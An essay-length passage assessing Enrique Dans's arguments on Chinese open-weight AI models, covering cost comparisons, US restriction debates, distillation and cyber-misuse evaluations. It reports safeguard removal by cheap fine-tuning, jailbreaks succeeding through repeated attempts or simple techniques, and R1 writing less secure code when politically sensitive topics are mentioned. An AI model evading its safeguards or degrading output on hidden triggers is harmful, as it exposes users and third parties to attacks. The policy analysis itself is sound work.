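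A week later, he warned that events missing from a model may vanish from our collective memory. The two views are compatible, though he doesn't connect them. DeepSeek's omission of Tiananmen doesn't harm a company that uses it to sort invoices, but if schools and newspapers choose the model for the same good reasons, their readers lose a great deal, and no single buyer has a reason to care.

His dismissal in January was too quick, even for companies. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50% more often when a request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this. It may be a side effect of the political training, but a buyer who never asks about politics could still get less secure code.

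Open weights offer a partial remedy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. But such training only helps on subjects that someone thought to test.

By July 2026 Dans no longer asked whom to align with. Xi Jinping had just told a conference in Shanghai that AI was a collective heritage of humanity, and had promised training for developing countries and AI weather systems for thirty of them. Dans called the offer a real opportunity for countries that will never be able to afford their own frontier model, but he thought it naive to see it as altruism. He argued that whoever supplies the technology ends up influencing how countries regulate it, where they store their data and which values it carries. He also thought that no great power, including the United States, is reliable once its basic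 interests are at stake.

In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels finds it a paradox that a closed society is winning over the world with open models while the most open society keeps most of its models closed. Dans sees less of a paradox and writes, "La apertura puede ser estratégica y seguir siendo apertura" (openness can be strategic and still be openness). Besides audits, he wants systems that work together and suppliers that can be replaced, so that Europe, India, Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia can combine models and stop using them when they choose.

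Replacement is the most practical of these demands. If China stops releasing new models, as Meta did for a while, a hospital in Bogotá that runs a Chinese model will be left with an ageing one and will need another supplier. If the hospital has kept its own test cases and hasn't tied its software to one model's quirks, it can probably switch in weeks. But it will need a good model to switch to, which is a strong reason for Dans to take more interest in Mistral AI.

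### Can a "good enough" model win?

Dans argues that the Chinese developers don't need to beat the best American model. He wrote in July 2026 that a model that is "suficientemente bueno" (good enough), open and cheap can be more disruptive than a slightly better one behind an expensive API. He added that once agents consume millions of tokens, differences in cost shape how companies organise their systems.

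The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3's coding and agent performance as close to that of leading proprietary systems. A lag of a few months will matter little to a firm that summarises contracts, but a lot to one that looks for security holes before attackers find them.

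To compare prices, suppose a firm's agent handles 20,000 customer complaints a month. An agent rereads its notes at every step, so assume it reads 100,000 tokens per complaint and writes 5,000. Fortune reports that Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for its newer GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025, and $0.25 and $2 for the smaller GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has since replaced both of these closed models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to today's prices.

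| Monthly use | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens read | $300 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 100 million tokens written | $50 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Total | $350 | $3,500 | $700 |

The Chinese model costs a tenth as much as GPT-5, the kind of difference Dans has in mind. But it costs half as much as GPT-5 mini, which means that much of the gap comes from comparing a light model with a flagship. Openness does help keep prices down, since any company with servers can offer an open-weight model and undercut its developer.

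The $3,150 monthly saving is also easy to lose. If an employee needs $5 worth of time to fix each complaint the agent gets wrong, the saving is gone once the cheaper model fails on 630 more complaints than the more expensive one, about 3% of the total. Dans is right about work in which mistakes cost little or software can catch them, but when mistakes are expensive, a "slightly better" model may be worth ten times the price.

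Customers have so far moved slowly. Fortune reports that by July 2026, services offering open-source and Chinese models had reached 6.1% of the American businesses that spend money on AI, up from 4.5% in January. These figures probably miss firms that download a model and run it themselves, but they are far from a victory. In *Cuando todos tienen la misma inteligencia artificial* ("When everyone has the same artificial intelligence"), Dans (2026) wrote in September that many American companies were exploring models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, a more modest claim that fits the figures better.

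Dans is more convincing on where this leads. In *La inteligencia ya no está en el modelo* ("The intelligence is no longer in the model"), he argues that models are becoming an interchangeable raw material, and that what matters is the software that chooses one for each task (Dans, 2026). In February 2025 he had described a company that would run its own model for some jobs and pay "a precio de oro" ("at the price of gold") for the most powerful one for others. In the complaints example, the firm could send every case to the cheap model first and only the difficult ones to the expensive model. If a tenth of the cases needed both, it would pay $700 a month. Both kinds of model would still be used, but the closed one would lose most of its sales.

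## Does he answer the case for restricting model weights?

Dans answers it only in part. In his column of 29 July 2026, he makes good arguments against banning Chinese open models. But he never mentions the danger that supporters of restriction stress most, which is that somebody will use a downloaded model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon.

The column came out during a dispute in Washington. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and four days later Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Dans argued that OpenAI and Anthropic need strong models to stay scarce because they have spent extraordinary sums on their own, and so were trying to move the contest "desde el mercado hacia el regulador" (from the market to the regulator).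 He said they had presented secrecy as security when it was largely a business model. He also accused them of hypocrisy, because after complaining for years about European regulation they now wanted barriers, compulsory evaluations and sanctions, and called rules that limit their rivals "seguridad nacional" (national security).

He thinks a ban would also backfire. It might slow the adoption of Chinese models in the United States, but it would push innovation abroad, deprive American start-ups of cheap tools and improve China's image as the supplier of open AI.

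His point about start-ups is well supported. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reported that nearly 200 start-ups warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic. These start-ups have an interest too, but two U.S. House committees hostile to Chinese AI later reached a similar view of the market. The Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers demand.

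### What did the companies ask for?

Dans puts OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and many start-ups on the other. The actual division was less clear. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Information reported that they also wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta.

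The other side replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibition. OpenAI and Google had also signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dans's column, published two days later, doesn't mention this. He may still have been right about OpenAI's conduct, since The Decoder relays a New York Times report that the company kept lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese models.

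Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with Dans about the effects of a ban, writing that it would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, because the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

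The charge of hypocrisy fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI lobbied in 2023 for a lighter European AI Act, though both companies signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which Meta refused to do. Axios reported that Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. Rules can favour rich companies even when those companies have to follow them, as critics said of the EU's draft AI Act, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of regulatory capture here too. But that complaint is different from the charge that the companies want rules only for others.

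### What has Washington done?

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. In June it held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not freely export, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not listed any organisation over distillation. A listing would not stop downloads. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, and anyone can download its GLM models.

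Officials have done more about chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). This is close to the first of Amodei's requests, but it does not restrict published weights.

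Four days later the House committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect cheap models to create a dependence that becomes expensive later. Dans made a similar point in July, when he wrote that giving away part of the technology may be the most effective way to control everything built on it. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which he has little reason to oppose.

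### Is distillation theft?

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to train their own. According to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, DeepSeek wanted Claude's reasoning and some censorship-safe answers to political questions, while Moonshot wanted its skill with code and tools. The House committees say federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and adds that everyone distills models.

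Dans accepts that the authorities should investigate fraudulent access, breach of contract and the systematic extraction of protected information. But he adds that even this is debatable ("e incluso eso es discutible"), because distillation is common throughout the industry. He finds it hard to see how training on huge quantities of other people's texts, images and programs can be legitimate innovation if learning from another model's answers is industrial espionage.

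This is a fair criticism, but it supports his concession better than his doubt about it. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The same distinction can be drawn for distillation. A developer may be entitled to learn from a rival's answers, but not to open accounts under false names to get them. The signatories of Microsoft's letter also separate ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, for which they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", and Amodei agrees with them.

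Amodei's main complaint, though, is about chip controls rather than property. Distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch, so he argues that it lets Chinese developers get round part of the controls and come within a few months of the leading American models. Dans doesn't answer this argument or Anthropic's warning that models distilled in this way lack the original's safeguards.

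A rough calculation helps assess the first point. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the three companies got 32 billion tokens in total, about 0.2% of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. They must have done most of the work themselves, although a model can learn far more per token from a strong model's worked answer than from an ordinary web page. The point about safeguards is weaker. A developer that has never distilled anything can also leave out safeguards, so the harm specific to distillation is that dangerous abilities spread sooner.

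Companies can also defend themselves without a new law. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Advocates of open models fear that if the government treats distillation as theft, it will end up restricting models whose developers never copied anyone. Dans has this in mind when he says that the legal boundary matters but nobody should draw it only around the incumbent's interests.

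### What changes when anyone has the weights?

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate programs, watch accounts for suspicious use, and ban offenders. If it discovers a serious problem, it can withdraw the model. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy, and further training can often remove them. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.AI's August 2026 model, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

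The core of the case for restriction, which Amodei makes briefly, is that developers can hardly put guardrails on open weights or monitor how people use them, and cannot withdraw them after release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, agrees, although it grants that open weights have real benefits. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it calls the release of a model with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

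### How useful are open models to an attacker?

The institute compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with no security training to ones that call for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

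The simulated networks had no defenders and no alarms, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded bank. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and the models' safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

Dans's point about the cost of running agents applies to attackers as much as to companies, because low prices help both. At list prices, one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make fewer than 120 attempts with Opus and more than 8,000 with DeepSeek's model, which made less progress on each.

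Official evaluators had published some of this before his column. On 8 July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6 and its safeguards and security as "mixed". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, used a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. Dans praised both models six days after the second assessment.

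The strongest evidence for restricting weights came after Dans wrote. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI held back the model's weights for two weeks so that security partners could evaluate it, then released them under the MIT licence. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)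 adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

There has also been at least one serious real case, a break-in at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the House committees say the attacker used an open-source testing tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use these models, but it would count against open weights in particular only if the attacker could not have done the same with a closed model or with DeepSeek's paid API.

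The evidence on biology is thinner. Amodei worries that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to organise, but he gives no figures. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it added at most a little to what other open models could already do. That result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but it can't be used to judge models released a year later.

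### Would the attacker have managed anyway?

Supporters of openness have a good reply to much of this. They say one should count only the risk a release adds beyond the risk already posed by search engines, existing hacking tools and closed models. If ten other programs can help a criminal write an equally convincing fraudulent email, withholding one model's weights protects nobody from such emails. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that for most kinds of misuse nobody had yet measured the added risk properly.

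People do misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. But Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines. Open models therefore add a real risk when they have abilities that the owners of closed models guard against misuse. The risk is greatest soon after an open model first gains such an ability, and it shrinks as defenders fix the flaws that attackers could exploit.

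Open weights can help with those repairs. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and a bank may prefer to search its own code for flaws without sending it to another company. Fasano and colleagues grant that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too. The institute's transparency team needs weights for some of its safety research. Amodei doubts that defenders gain more than attackers overall. He may well be right about biology, where a software update can't fix a population's vulnerability. In cybersecurity, the balance depends on how quickly people install the repairs, and a small hospital may take months.

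Dans makes none of these security arguments. He writes about price, competition and independence, and comes closest to one when he says that Hugging Face needs models that people can inspect and adapt. Shao and Graylin (2026) make a very similar case in *Has the AI race shifted*, but they also argue that if criminals can misuse open models, the United States and China have more reason to agree on safeguards.

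So Dans gives a reason to distrust Anthropic's motives, but no reason to think GLM-5.3 is harmless. The test results don't address his worry about power either. When Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, it gave access only to defenders it trusted, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that a private company decided who could use the best tool for finding holes in software that everybody depends on. Security teams that weren't on the list had to wait for somebody to release a comparable model.

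Compulsory testing by a public body could partly address both concerns, especially if it exempted small models, as Amodei proposes. Dans counts "evaluaciones obligatorias" (compulsory evaluations) among the barriers that American companies want for their rivals, yet a week earlier he had asked for audits of open models. He could consistently accept the tests and object to letting the incumbents design them. But he does not say what he would do with a strong open model that failed. Forbidding its release would leave such abilities with a few companies, while allowing it would give them to criminals too. An American law would also not bind a developer in Beijing, so Amodei concedes that effective testing would need China's agreement.
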